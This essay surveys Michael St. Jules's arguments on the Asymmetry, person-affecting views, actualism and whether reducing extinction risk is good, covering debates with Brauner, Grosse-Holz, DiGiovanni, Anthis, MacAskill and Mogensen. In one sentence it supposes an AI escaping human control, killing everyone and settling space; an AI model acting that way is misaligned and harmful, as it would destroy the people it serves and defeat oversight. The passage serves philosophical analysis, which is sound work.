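# Michael St. Jules on suffering, extinction and the value of the long-term future

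## Why the value of the future decides how much extinction matters

Michael St. Jules is an independent researcher who publishes on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. His listed interests there include philosophy of mind, person-affecting views, decision theory, s-risks and indirect effects on wild animals, and many of his posts are about fish and fishing. In population ethics, which compares outcomes containing different people or different numbers of people, he holds that we have reason to prevent miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones for their own sake. This view conflicts with a well-known argument that preventing human extinction is one of the most important things anyone can do.

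### The longtermist argument

The argument comes from longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate the number of future lives by multiplying how long humanity might last by how large its population might be. If our species survives as long as a typical mammal species, it has more than 200,000 years left, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. A civilisation that stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives in each century, would contain 100 trillion (10¹⁴) future lives. One that fills the Solar System would contain 10²⁷. If conscious digital minds are possible and spread across the Milky Way, the figure is 10⁴⁵.

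The larger scenarios can dominate the result even if they are unlikely. Expected value multiplies each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, so a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number of future people. But a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives by itself.

Extinction would remove all of these lives, so even a tiny cut in its probability looks very valuable. A project that lowers that probability by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, or 100 million, counting the 100 trillion lives of the most modest scenario. Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for doing good in the near term is malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000. At that price, saving 100 million lives would cost $400 billion.

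The sum assumes that survival lasts. Hutchinson (2026) points out in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* that if humans died out a few decades later anyway, that would cancel the effect of saving them now. Still, most of the disagreement is about value rather than demography. In *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, Karnofsky asks whether preventing extinction is more like saving 8 billion lives, 80 billion (the next ten generations) or 625 quadrillion. The answer depends on what a future life is worth and to whom.

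The longtermist calculation counts every future life as a gain. This is right only if future lives are good on balance and we have reason to create good lives.

It isn't obvious that future lives will be good, or that creating good lives is a reason to act. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, observes that people who want a long happy future might manage only to make it long. Work against extinction therefore raises the chance of a long miserable future as well as a long happy one. Karnofsky feels conflicted about whether giving life to someone who would otherwise never have existed is as good as preventing a premature death. He would work on the risks from advanced AI in any case, because he thinks they are so large and so neglected that much more modest estimates of the number of people affected would justify it. So someone who doubts that creating happy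 people is valuable can still want very much to prevent extinction, but not because of the astronomical number of happy people who could live in the future.

It also matters which of the two assumptions someone rejects. If future lives will be bad on balance, then survival is bad in expectation and lowering the risk of extinction may do harm. If creating happy lives is merely neutral, neither conclusion follows, because someone can expect our descendants to live wonderful lives and still see no reason to bring them into existence. Thinking that the value of the future is uncertain does not commit someone to thinking it is neutral or negative. These positions often appear together in Forum debates, but they need separate arguments.

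### Total views, person-affecting views and s-risks

Greaves and MacAskill use the total view in their calculations, on which an outcome is better the greater its sum of wellbeing. They treat this as a simplification and argue that the case for longtermism survives without it. If ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 5, the total is 50 billion. Adding ten billion more people at the same level doubles the total. On the total view, this is a very large improvement, even though none of the original people is better off.

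Person-affecting views deny this. They hold that what matters is how outcomes affect individuals, not how much wellbeing exists, and that someone who never exists has not missed out on anything. On these views, we should make people happy rather than create additional happy people.

Most people who find the slogan attractive still think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but agony. The Asymmetry combines these two thoughts into the view that we have strong reason not to create miserable lives but little or no reason to create happy ones. In *MichaelStJules's Quick takes*, St. Jules uses a version on which the fact that a life would be worth living gives at most a relatively weak reason to create it.

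St. Jules denies that the Asymmetry leads to antinatalism, the view that creating new lives is generally wrong. On a crude reading, good lives never make up for bad ones, so the Asymmetry seems to imply that any future with even one miserable life is bad. But in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate that Tremlett (2025) organised on the Forum, St. Jules noted that good lives might be able to offset bad ones even if good lives alone give us no reason to create them.

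Suffering-focused ethics departs from the total view in a different way. It is a family of moral views that give preventing suffering primary or special importance. Some count suffering more heavily than happiness, while others hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. These views can apply equally to people who already exist and people who might, and they can still add up everyone's welfare, with more weight on suffering. A person can therefore accept the Asymmetry and still weigh pleasure against pain conventionally within an existing life, or reject the Asymmetry and still put suffering first.

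An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Scale here means the absolute amount of suffering, not its share of the whole, so a very large population could suffer on that scale even if almost every life went well and no one intended harm. Suppose humanity builds a civilisation of 10¹⁸ lives, Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for an Earth with digital minds, and all but one life in a million goes well. That leaves a trillion miserable lives, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today. On the total view, such a future could still be extremely good, but it would contain suffering on a scale that Earth's human population has never approached.

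### Will the future be good?

Before St. Jules entered the 2025 debate, writers on the Forum had argued for years about whether future lives will be good on balance. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) make the fullest case for optimism in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They assume the total view for most of their estimate, so creating good lives counts in favour of survival. They concentrate on futures in which our descendants settle space, because those futures contain nearly all the expected beings.

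Brauner and Grosse-Holz first estimate the future's value by scaling up the present, but this settles very little. Human lives seem to be positive on average. The lives of farmed animals are probably negative, since 93% of these animals live on factory farms, and the lives of wild animals may be negative too, though this is unclear. The result then depends on how much small animals count, because insects and spiders outnumber humans by at least a hundred million to one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model gave space settlement a positive value when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, but a negative value when they used the square root of that number.

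Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a stronger argument based on what future agents will want. Those agents will have powerful technology, and their aims might match what we would value on reflection, be exactly opposed to it, or have nothing to do with it. Exact opposition is improbable because the range of possible aims is vast. Agents who share some of our values will deliberately make good things, whereas very few agents will deliberately make bad ones. This is a good argument about intentions, but much of the worst suffering is a side effect, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge. People built factory farms to get meat, not to make animals suffer, and future agents might use sentient digital minds as tools with the same indifference. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that even a little concern for such minds could make a large difference, and that minds created to be happy could outweigh the side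 effects.

Anthony DiGiovanni answered them in 2021 with a critique that Pilz, Bergman and colleagues recommended in a later reply. He thinks the optimism about side effects is premature. Someone in 1921 who predicted that moral progress would prevent any large increase in the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong, and people find it harder to empathise with artificial minds than with animals. He adds that good futures may be harder to produce than bad ones. If value is complex, as many longtermists believe, a good world has to meet many conditions, while pain alone is enough to make a world terrible. A future that falls somewhat short of the ideal could then contain a lot of suffering and little of what we care about.

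DiGiovanni also disputes how happiness is weighed against suffering on the total view. The view implies that a world with a huge number of people in agony can be better than a world of purely happy people, provided the first world also contains enough lives that are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. He sees it as a reason to give weight to suffering-focused views, on which a future with more happiness than misery may still not be worth having. But he argues explicitly against trying to raise the risk of extinction, partly because altruists should cooperate with people who hold other values and partly because such attempts could cause other catastrophes. He would work on reducing s-risks instead.

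Brauner and Grosse-Holz emphasize that even a pessimist might want humanity to survive if whatever replaced it would be worse. Human extinction, the end of the human lineage, differs from total extinction, the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth, including AI. An AI that escaped human control could kill everyone and then settle space itself. Another species or extraterrestrials could also settle space much later. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the results to be worse in these cases because the settlers' values would probably overlap less with ours. DiGiovanni argues that, for someone who thinks human expansion would be bad, survival is the lesser evil only if the alternative is more than 1/p times as bad, where p is the probability that it happens. If there is a one-in-four chance that others would settle space in our absence, their expansion has to be more than four times as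 bad as ours. He doubts that the evidence supports any such multiple.

Survivors might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere in the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guessed that future agents would devote 40 times as many resources to aims we would endorse on reflection as to directly opposed aims, and concluded that rescue would outweigh harm. DiGiovanni thought no one should assume a ratio above 10 to 1. Replacing their ratio with 10 to 1, and changing nothing else in their estimate, reverses the conclusion. Both ratios are guesses that don't come from data, so nobody knows whether rescue would outweigh harm.

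Both camps think it helps less than it seems to keep humanity alive and let wiser descendants decide whether to expand. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that indifferent or malicious agents probably control the worst futures and would not use the option well, so the option is missing where we would most need it. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, calls the argument circular because it assumes that our descendants will choose well, which is what is in dispute.

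Jacy Reese Anthis's essay is the broadest survey of the question. It lists humanity's record of progress, people's tendency to want good things more than bad, and the gains from cooperation as reasons to expect a good future. Its reasons to doubt this are humanity's record of cruelty, the use of suffering as a threat, and the likelihood that many future minds will have no power to protect themselves. Anthis scored each argument and combined the scores by several methods. The total came out highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These scores reflect one person's subjective weights, as Anthis stresses, and are not a forecast. They do support the narrower point that a future whose value is only slightly above zero is not enough to justify putting extinction first, because work on preventing extinction competes with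 work on making the future better.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz concluded that reducing extinction risk is positive in expectation on most consequentialist views, neutral on some and extremely valuable on others. They relied partly on side benefits that do not depend on a happy future in space, such as fewer global catastrophes and more international cooperation. The disagreement continued in May 2026, when a commenter replying to Hutchinson called it "incredibly uncertain" whether reducing extinction risk has positive expected value.

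Anthis thanks 25 people for feedback, including St. Jules, Brauner and DiGiovanni. But Anthis accepts the total view and doubts only that the total will be large, whereas St. Jules mainly objects to counting happy new lives as gains at all. At the symposium Tremlett organised in March 2025, St. Jules said his "biggest doubt" about the value of reducing extinction risk was his intuition that ensuring future people exist does not make things better for their own sake. If they are going to exist anyway, he wants their lives to go well. He added that he had not thought much about how to trade suffering against pleasure within lives that will exist regardless, and that he could imagine doing it as a classical utilitarian would.

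This objection would stand even if we knew that all 100 trillion people in the modest scenario would be happy. Brauner and Grosse-Holz would then value a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk at 100 million lives. St. Jules would value it at about 8,000 lives, counting only people already alive, because in his view happy future lives give us no reason, for their own sake, to bring them about.

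## 2019 to January 2025: why St. Jules sees no reason to create happy lives

In 2019 St. Jules defended the Asymmetry in two Forum posts that start from interests rather than people. He uses "interest" to mean something an individual values that can be more or less satisfied, where more satisfaction makes the individual better off. In *Conditional interests, asymmetries and EA priorities* he claims that interests give us reasons to satisfy them but no reason to bring them into existence. People who never exist have no interests, so the fact that someone would be happy gives us no reason, for that person's sake, to create them.

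He supports the claim mostly with analogies, some of which come from the philosopher Johann Frick. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but being able to keep a promise is no reason to make one. Owning the equipment to climb Everest is no reason to climb it if you don't want to. Being able to make people want a product and then sell it to them doesn't give a company a reason to do so. St. Jules applies the same reasoning to the argument, sometimes made about farming, that we do animals a favour by breeding them, provided they live well. He replies that their good lives are no reason to breed them.

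One commenter objected that the argument applies equally to suffering and joy. A suffering mind has an interest in not existing and a joyful mind has an interest in existing, and if we create neither, there are no interests to consider. The commenter said St. Jules needs a further principle, that unsatisfied interests are bad while satisfied ones are neutral, and that the asymmetry comes entirely from this principle. St. Jules returned to promises. He argued that knowing you would break a promise is a reason not to make it, but knowing you would keep it is no reason to make it. He is right about promises, but the commenter doubted that lives are like promises in this respect, so the analogy can't settle the disagreement.

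The other 2019 post has a better answer, that we should avoid choices we would then have reason to undo. Suppose a couple have a child who will be miserable, and they ignore the misery because the child doesn't exist yet. Once the child is born, they have to take the misery into account, and they wish they had chosen differently. They could repeat the mistake with one child after another. St. Jules compares this to a money pump, a series of trades that each look reasonable but together leave the trader worse off. A couple who decide against having a happy child don't face this problem, because no child exists to give them a reason to change their minds.

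This shows that the choice to have no child is stable, but it doesn't rule out the total view's claim that something good is lost.

The 2019 approach also came close to antinatalism. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the best possible life has a wellbeing of 100 and a particular child would have 60. A life at 100 is better than a life at 60, but by the Asymmetry it is no better than no life. A life at 60 is therefore worse than no life, as is every other life that falls short of perfect. Nobody can actually offer this child 100, so the argument relies on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that how two options rank does not depend on which other options are available. St. Jules noted that rejecting this principle can avoid the conclusion, and recommended a theory by the philosopher Christopher Meacham that rejects it.

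### The object view

In January 2025 St. Jules rebuilt his case in three posts of a sequence, *Radical empathy*. He starts from the many ways something can seem good or bad to someone, including pleasure, unpleasantness, desire, approval and moral judgement, and gives weight to all of them. He then argues for the object view, which holds that what matters is the thing someone cares about, not their pleasure or satisfaction as such. On this view, if a mother and her child are distressed because they are apart, we should reunite them rather than drug them until they feel better, because they care about each other and not just about how they feel.

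Pleasure still matters on this view when people care about it, as most of us do. Someone who would enjoy skiing is better off skiing more, and death can be bad because it takes away things a person would have enjoyed. St. Jules can therefore want existing people to have longer and more pleasant lives without wanting to create extra happy people.

He combines the object view with actualism, the view that we should judge an outcome by the preferences of those who exist if it comes about. In his example, a woman called Alice adopts a child, Bobby, after his parents die, and comes to love him for his own sake. Bobby's life with Alice is good, but it would have been better if his parents had lived, in which case Alice would never have met him.

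Some moral views treat Alice's love as good in itself and so count it in favour of the outcome in which Bobby's parents die. St. Jules thinks this misunderstands her love. Because Alice wants what is best for Bobby, her love itself favours his parents' survival, even though she would then never have come to love him. If they do survive, she does not love Bobby and has no reason to object.

The example shows that a positive attitude isn't always a reason to bring about the outcome that contains it. St. Jules needs a further argument to extend this to happy lives, because Alice, out of love, favours an outcome in which that love doesn't exist, whereas a happy person usually favours the outcome in which they exist.

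### Nonexistence against pain, and against pleasure

He compares a person never existing with that person existing and having a painful experience they find unpleasant, and then with them existing and having an experience they find pleasant. Nothing else that anyone cares about differs between the options, so parents' wishes, for example, don't affect either comparison.

In his "deliberation path" argument, we imagine that we have chosen one option and check whether the preferences that exist under it favour the other. If they do, we switch, and we repeat this until we have no reason to switch. If we start with the painful life, the person wants not to have the pain, so we switch to nonexistence. No one exists there to want the pain back, so we stay. If we start with nonexistence, we stay for the same reason, so both paths end there.

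For pleasure, where we end up depends on where we start. If we start with the pleasant life, the person likes the experience, so we stay there. If we start with nonexistence, no one exists to want the pleasure, so we stay there too. St. Jules concludes that both options are permissible.

The "best in the outcome" argument gives the same results without any switching. An option passes if it is best according to all the preferences that exist in that option. The painful life fails because the person in it would prefer not to have the pain. The pleasant life passes. Nonexistence passes in both cases, trivially, because it contains no preferences that could count against it.

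| Choice | If we start with nonexistence | If we start with existence | Options that are best by their own preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistence or pain | Stay | Switch to nonexistence | Nonexistence only |
| Nonexistence or pleasure | Stay | Stay | Both |

St. Jules applies the same test to pain and pleasure and gives neither extra weight. The results differ because the person's attitude exists only in the option where the person exists. An attitude against the pain gives us a reason to leave that option. An attitude in favour of the pleasure gives us a reason to stay in it, but not a reason to leave nonexistence, where no one has that attitude.

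Sometimes the test seems to give no stable answer. The philosopher Krister Bykvist imagines someone who will wish they were single if they marry and wish they were married if they stay single. St. Jules would compare how strong the two preferences would be and choose the option the person would mind less. He treats a case from the philosopher Jack Spencer the same way. In that case, we have to create one of two people, both of whom would be miserable, but one more so. Each would prefer that we had created the other, but the more miserable person would prefer it more strongly, so we should create the less miserable one.

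This is sensible, but it adds to the original test, which neither option passes in these cases. St. Jules also concedes that most existing views of this kind have problems when there are more than two options.

### The reversal objection

William MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is a leading defence of longtermism, thinks any good argument against creating miserable people is also a good argument for creating happy ones. Nick Beckstead made a similar point in his 2013 doctoral thesis. If we shouldn't create miserable people because they would have a complaint against us, then we seem to have a matching reason to create happy people, because they would be glad we created them.

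St. Jules replies that his actualist arguments can't be reversed like this. Someone who exists can complain because they would prefer the alternative, or be glad because they prefer things as they are. The two cases would match only if someone who never existed could complain about not existing, which is impossible. On this view, MacAskill is wrong about "any argument", because the actualist argument counts against creating misery without counting in favour of creating happiness.

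But this doesn't refute the total view, whose defenders can agree that nobody in an empty world misses the happiness and still hold that the world is worse without it. St. Jules denies this because he thinks things matter only if they matter to someone. Most of the disagreement is about that claim, and the two comparisons can't establish it because both already count only the preferences that exist in each outcome.

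Vinding (2022), in *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”*, offers other arguments that can't be reversed. One is that suffering is a problem wherever it occurs, while a lack of pleasure is a problem only if someone is deprived of it. Another relies on theories on which happiness is freedom from craving or frustration, so untroubled contentment is as good as intense pleasure. In 2019, St. Jules defended a view of this kind for people who think only experiences matter. His actualist arguments don't depend on it, since they place no limit on how intense or welcome pleasure can be.

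MacAskill also cites a survey by Lucius Caviola and colleagues in which people were as positive about creating a happy person as they were negative about creating an unhappy one. Vinding points out that other results from the same research were far from symmetrical. On average, participants thought a population needed at least three happy people for every unhappy one to be better than no population. In a pilot study about creating a new world, the median answer was 100 to one.

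In another pilot, participants rated the creation of a new person on a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good). On average, they rated creating an unhappy person 1.4 and creating a happy person 4.4, barely above the midpoint. One of the researchers reported this result in a comment on Vinding's post and warned against drawing strong conclusions from any single study, because the wording of the question made a large difference.

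These surveys only partly support the Asymmetry. Someone who requires three, or even 100, happy people for each unhappy person still thinks that enough happy people can make it better to create a population than not to.

### Pleasure and suffering

In *Pleasure and suffering are not conceptual opposites*, a short post from August 2024, St. Jules also argues that the opposite of pleasure is unpleasantness. Suffering involves both unpleasantness and a desire that pulls at our attention. If an unpleasant experience were easy to ignore, we would call it mild suffering at most, and perhaps not suffering at all. We can more easily imagine intense pleasure that doesn't pull strongly at our attention.

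He cites evidence that pleasure and desire depend on different mechanisms in the brain. People who took drugs that suppress dopamine reported wanting cocaine and similar drugs less but did not report enjoying them less. The evidence is less clear for physical pain, whose unpleasantness may not be separable in practice from the urge to make it stop. St. Jules regards this as unsettled. In a podcast interview in May 2025, he returned to the question of whether feeling good is the opposite of feeling bad.

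The distinction helps explain why intense suffering seems more urgent than a lack of intense pleasure. It also answers the worry that some drug-induced feelings may not be about anything, in which case the object view gives no reason to care about them. St. Jules accepts this implication for pleasure but is more hesitant about unpleasantness. He thinks intense suffering would still generally count, because the desires and attention it involves are directed at something.

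None of this proves the Asymmetry, because pleasure can also come with strong desires. Someone who enjoys an experience and badly wants it to continue seems much closer to the positive counterpart of someone who suffers. The actualist arguments don't depend on the distinction, since ordinary unpleasantness is enough to make a person prefer not to have an experience.

### Can good lives offset bad ones?

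Real futures would contain both good and bad lives, and nobody knows in advance how many of each. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, shows how easily the Asymmetry can go wrong in such cases. He considers a theory on which we should minimise harm. The harm to a person is the largest amount by which they could have been better off under another option, with never existing counted as zero. If the only alternative is not to exist, a life at −1 contains one unit of harm and a life at +1 contains none, so the theory implies the Asymmetry.

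Suppose we can create a woman called Eve, whose wellbeing depends on a coin toss. She gets 100 if the coin lands heads or tails and −1 if it lands on its edge. If we minimise expected harm, we ought not to create her, however unlikely the edge is, because creating her carries a tiny expected harm and not creating her carries none. Since anyone's life might turn out badly, the theory would forbid having children in general, at least as far as the children's own interests are concerned. Thomas rejects this and proposes that we look at the new person's expected wellbeing instead. Eve's is close to 100, so we may create her but don't have to.

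St. Jules combines this idea with another of Thomas's, which looks at new people as a group. The result, the Expectational Group-Level Asymmetry, applies when we choose between creating no one and creating some additional people, with no effect on anyone who would exist either way. We ought not to create the new people if their total expected wellbeing is negative, and we may create them but don't have to if it is positive.

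Suppose, with invented numbers, that a future has a 90% chance of total wellbeing of +100 and a 10% chance of −200. Its expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = +70, so creating it is permissible but not required. If the chance of the good outcome is only 60%, the expected value is 60 − 80 = −20, and we ought not to create it. The verdict changes when that chance is two in three, where the expected value is zero.

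On the total view, the answer for the second future is the same, but we ought to create the first. On a stricter, antinatalist Asymmetry, good lives never offset bad ones, and the chance of a good life never offsets the risk of a bad one. We should then create neither future, even if the first had a 99.9% chance of the good outcome.

St. Jules uses the Expectational Group-Level Asymmetry, without committing himself to it, to show that the Asymmetry needn't be antinatalist. Each of his two comparisons involves a single preference, and he says there are several ways to extend them to more complicated cases. The comparisons don't determine how to weigh +100 against −200.

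The philosopher Nils Holtug argued that good lives can't cancel out bad ones if they give us no reason to create them, and that the Asymmetry therefore favours extinction. He reasoned that a few of the billions of people who might live in the future would certainly be miserable, which counts against creating them, and that the happiness of everyone else wouldn't offset this. Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, replies that Holtug assumes that combining something bad with something neutral always gives a bad result. Supporters of the Asymmetry have independent reasons to reject this assumption.

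Mogensen first explains why "neutral" can't mean "equally good". Suppose one person has a wellbeing of 5 and we could add a second person at 5 or at 6. If each addition left the world exactly as good as before, the two additions would be equally good. But adding the person at 6 is clearly better. Mogensen therefore follows the philosopher John Broome in treating the larger and smaller populations as incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

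He then compares three populations. A dash means that the person doesn't exist.

| Population | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | – | – |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

C seems better than B, because the third person gains four units and the second loses only two. The Asymmetry implies that A is not better than B, because B adds only lives worth living. If A were better than C, it would also have to be better than B, so A is not better than C, even though C adds a bad life as well as a good one. The good life cancels the bad one without making C better than A. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can swallow up bad things.

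Mogensen makes the same point against David Benatar, the best-known defender of antinatalism, who argues that any suffering makes a life worse than never existing. Benatar accepts that a life with some pleasure and no suffering, say with welfare of 1 in each of two periods, is no worse than never existing. A life with welfare of 5 in the first period and −1 in the second seems better than this one. If so, it can't be worse than never existing, even though it contains suffering.

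Mogensen's argument depends on accepting that C is better than B. Someone who thinks that no gain to one person can make up for pushing another into misery will reject that step, and so also the conclusion that good lives can offset bad ones. Mogensen does establish that someone can accept the Asymmetry without having to welcome extinction.

Greedy neutrality has a drawback for people who find person-affecting views attractive. In another of Broome's examples, one person has a wellbeing of 5, and we could instead have that person and a new person at 4 each. The original person would lose a unit, and we had no reason to create the new life, yet by the same reasoning the result is not worse. Broome takes this as evidence that adding good lives isn't neutral, whereas Mogensen thinks that supporters of the Asymmetry can accept this implication.

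## 2024 and 2025: objections to the Asymmetry and his replies

St. Jules raised some of the hardest objections to his view himself. One is Bykvist's case of a person who will regret either marrying or staying single. Bykvist accepts that whether an act is right can depend on whether you do it, and objects only when this makes a theory impossible to follow. That happens here, because whichever option you choose, you ought to have chosen the other. St. Jules's rule of following the stronger preference fixes this. Suppose the wish to be single would have a strength of 3 if you married, and the wish to be married would have a strength of 5 if you didn't. You should then marry, because you would regret it less. The same rule settles Spencer's case of the two miserable people.

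### Three options

When people's preferences conflict, an actualist has to weigh them against each other. Under weak actualism, which the philosopher Caspar Hare discussed in 2007, an option is permissible if no other option is better, on balance, for the people who exist if it is chosen. This already allows replacement when there are only two options. Suppose Bob can either go on living or die and be replaced by a new person, Sally, who would gain more than he loses. St. Jules accepts that weak actualism permits both options, since each is best overall for the people who exist if it is chosen.

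When there are three options, weak actualism can require choices that people who favor person-affecting views would usually reject. In April 2024, St. Jules discussed three possible futures from the philosopher Michael Huemer. One million people exist in all three of them, and another 99 million exist in two.

| Future | Wellbeing of the original million | Wellbeing of the other 99 million | Total, in millions |
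|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | – | 100 |
| A+ | 101 | 1 | 200 |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 300 |

If only A and Z are available, weak actualism permits both, because the people in A are much better off there than in Z, and the people in Z, taken together, have more wellbeing there than in A. But A+ is slightly better than A for everyone in A, so once A+ is available, A is no longer permissible. A+ isn't permissible either, because Z is better overall for the people in A+. Only Z is then permissible, which is a form of the Repugnant Conclusion, the view that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very happy people.

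St. Jules prefers a method from the economist Partha Dasgupta. We first rule out any option that is worse than another with the same number of people, then choose the remaining option that is best for the people who will exist whatever we do. We rule out A+ because Z has the same number of people, higher total welfare and a fairer distribution. The original million prefer A to Z, so we choose A. St. Jules thinks the original people would be too selfish if they chose A+ when they could have chosen Z. If they choose A, they each give up one unit and nobody else has a complaint.

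He points out that the method is fragile. If Z had one more person, its population would no longer match that of A+, so Z couldn't rule out A+, and we would end up choosing A+. He suggests that we instead rule out an option when several theories of value all rank another above it. The total view and the average view, which ranks populations by their average wellbeing, both rank Z above A+ with or without the extra person. They rank A and A+ differently, so A is not ruled out.

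Dasgupta's method also needs a separate rule against creating miserable people, and St. Jules considered two. The first counts every additional miserable life against an option, however many happy lives come with it. The second lets happy lives offset miserable ones. He called the first "quite antinatalist" but said he found it intuitive. He has also said that the Asymmetry needn't be antinatalist. These statements are consistent, but they show he is more sympathetic to the stricter view than his defence of the milder one suggests.

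The same problem arises if artificial minds could replace us. St. Jules describes three possible futures. In the first, 8 billion living humans and a trillion future humans each have a wellbeing of 1,000. In the second, these humans each have 2,000, and 10 trillion artificial minds with lives barely worth living serve them. In the third, the 8 billion die early, no more humans follow them, and 11 trillion artificial minds each have a wellbeing of 10,000. If the first and third are the only options, weak actualism permits either, but it requires the third once the second is also available. St. Jules's preferred version of Dasgupta's method selects the first. He did not find the third future absurd, though. He thinks people today should make some sacrifices for future generations, whoever those turn out to be, and he asked why it should matter whether they are human.

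St. Jules thinks weak actualism goes wrong by ignoring where each choice would lead, and that we should reason backwards from those outcomes. In Huemer's example, the people in A would presumably then stay there. They would otherwise want to move to A+, but the larger population there would want to move on to Z, which would leave the original million with only 3 each.

The page for *Radical empathy* describes a fifth piece, apparently still unpublished, that develops the technical side of his view by treating changing preferences and population ethics as games with several players and steps. In a comment listed on his Forum profile, St. Jules says his work on backward reasoning is an unpublished draft that he would be happy to share. His published posts therefore don't yet contain a full theory for choices among three or more options. He also says it is unclear how to extend Dasgupta's method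 to cases where we don't know how many people will exist, which include almost every decision about extinction.

### Replacing what someone cares about

In July 2024, *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* argued that replacement can also happen within one life. St. Jules adapted an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagines that he loves his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove all these attachments and leave him with an obsessive desire to read about science. He would be happier over his lifetime, and more of his desires would be satisfied. If a person's welfare consists only of happiness and satisfied desires, the pill is good for him even if he hates the idea of taking it.

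St. Jules thinks that if Arneson would rather keep his attachments, taking the pill would be worse for him. One objection is that people are often wrong about what is good for them. St. Jules agrees that someone can neglect feelings they have now or will have later. But Arneson will have the new desires only if he takes the pill, so if he refuses it, he isn't neglecting anything he will care about.

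Another answer is that the pill would be good for Arneson but that we have a duty not to force it on him. St. Jules replies that such a duty wouldn't necessarily give us a reason to stop someone else from doing so, and that it is odd to protect Arneson from something that would benefit him. Arneson himself suggests that the two lives may be too different to compare, in which case we should be neither glad nor sad if a friend swallowed the pill by accident. St. Jules objects that we would then have no reason to prevent the accident.

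His solution is a preference-affecting view, which applies the person-affecting slogan to preferences. On this view, we have reason to satisfy the preferences people have, but not to create new ones in order to satisfy them. The view explains why the pill can be bad for Arneson, but weak actualism isn't enough to support it. If Arneson takes the pill and his new desires outweigh his old ones, taking it is best according to all the preferences in that outcome, so weak actualism permits it. St. Jules needs a further rule that stops new preferences from outweighing old ones, which the unpublished work is meant to provide, among other things.

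He also considers a compromise view that replacing people or their attachments is justified if the gain is large enough, but he rejects it because he thinks it still imposes our concerns on others. The compromise would matter a great deal for extinction, because so many future lives are possible that their happiness could easily exceed any fixed threshold.

### Can we benefit people whose identities we change?

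At the symposium that Tremlett organised in March 2025, St. Jules argued that improving our descendants' lives should take priority over making sure they exist. MacAskill asked how we could benefit them, given that almost anything we do changes who will exist. A large policy affects when people meet and have children, and a child conceived at a different moment is a different child. After a few centuries, the policy will have produced an almost entirely different population, and nobody in it will be better off than they would otherwise have been. This is the nonidentity problem. MacAskill noted that aliens are an exception, because our actions today don't affect which aliens exist, so we could benefit particular aliens by leaving them resources.

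St. Jules agreed that we probably don't benefit future people in this strict sense, but replied that "wide" person-affecting views still let us compare different people. On these views, if Alice would have a better life than Bob, it is better to create Alice than Bob, but we have no reason to create either rather than no one.

This is a reasonable position, but it doesn't follow from his two actualist arguments for the Asymmetry. Suppose Alice would have a wellbeing of 10 and Bob a wellbeing of 5. Whichever of them we create will be glad we did, so both options pass the test and we may create Bob. The rule about stronger preferences doesn't help, because St. Jules introduced it for cases in which neither option passes, such as choosing which of two miserable people to create. He therefore needs a separate argument for the wide view, and without one his case for improving the far future is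 much weaker than his case against creating misery.

### Mogensen's four outcomes

Mogensen, who had earlier argued that the Asymmetry doesn't favour extinction, told the symposium that he thinks the Asymmetry is mistaken. His argument, which he credited to Teruji Thomas and possibly Tomi Francis, compares four outcomes. A dash means that the person doesn't exist.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
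| First person | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second person | −2 | – | 2 | −2 |
| Third person | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth person | – | 2 | – | – |
| Total | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

B seems clearly better than A, because it has two happy people in place of a miserable one. Mogensen argues that someone who thinks adding happy people is neutral can't say this. B and C are equally good, because each contains one person at 5 and two at 2. C and D contain the same people, and Mogensen says that D is better because it has more wellbeing. If so, D is better than B. If B were better than A, D would be better than A too. But D only adds a happy person to A, so by neutrality it isn't better than A, which means B isn't either.

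C and D both have a total wellbeing of 9, so the claim that D has more is an arithmetic slip. But the argument needs only the weaker claim that D is at least as good as C. D is then at least as good as B, and if B were better than A, D would still be better than A. Raising the third person's wellbeing in D from 6 to 7 would also restore Mogensen's original version.

A more serious worry is that D makes the second person miserable so that the third can be happier, so someone who gives extra weight to the worst off may deny that D is as good as C. But we could raise the third person's wellbeing in D to 60 or 600. To resist every version of the argument, they would have to say that no gain to the third person could make up for the second person's misery, which is a much stronger claim than the Asymmetry.

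Applying weak actualism to pairs of outcomes shows where St. Jules's approach fails. Here, one outcome counts as better than another if it passes the weak actualist test and the other does not.

- B is better than A. The two people in A have a total of 3 there and would have 5 in B, so A fails. The people in B have 9 there and would have 5 in A, so B passes.
- D is better than B. The people in B have 9 there and would have 11 in D, so B fails. The people in D have 9 there and would have 7 in B, so D passes.
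- D is not better than A. The people in A have 3 in either outcome, so A passes, and D passes too.

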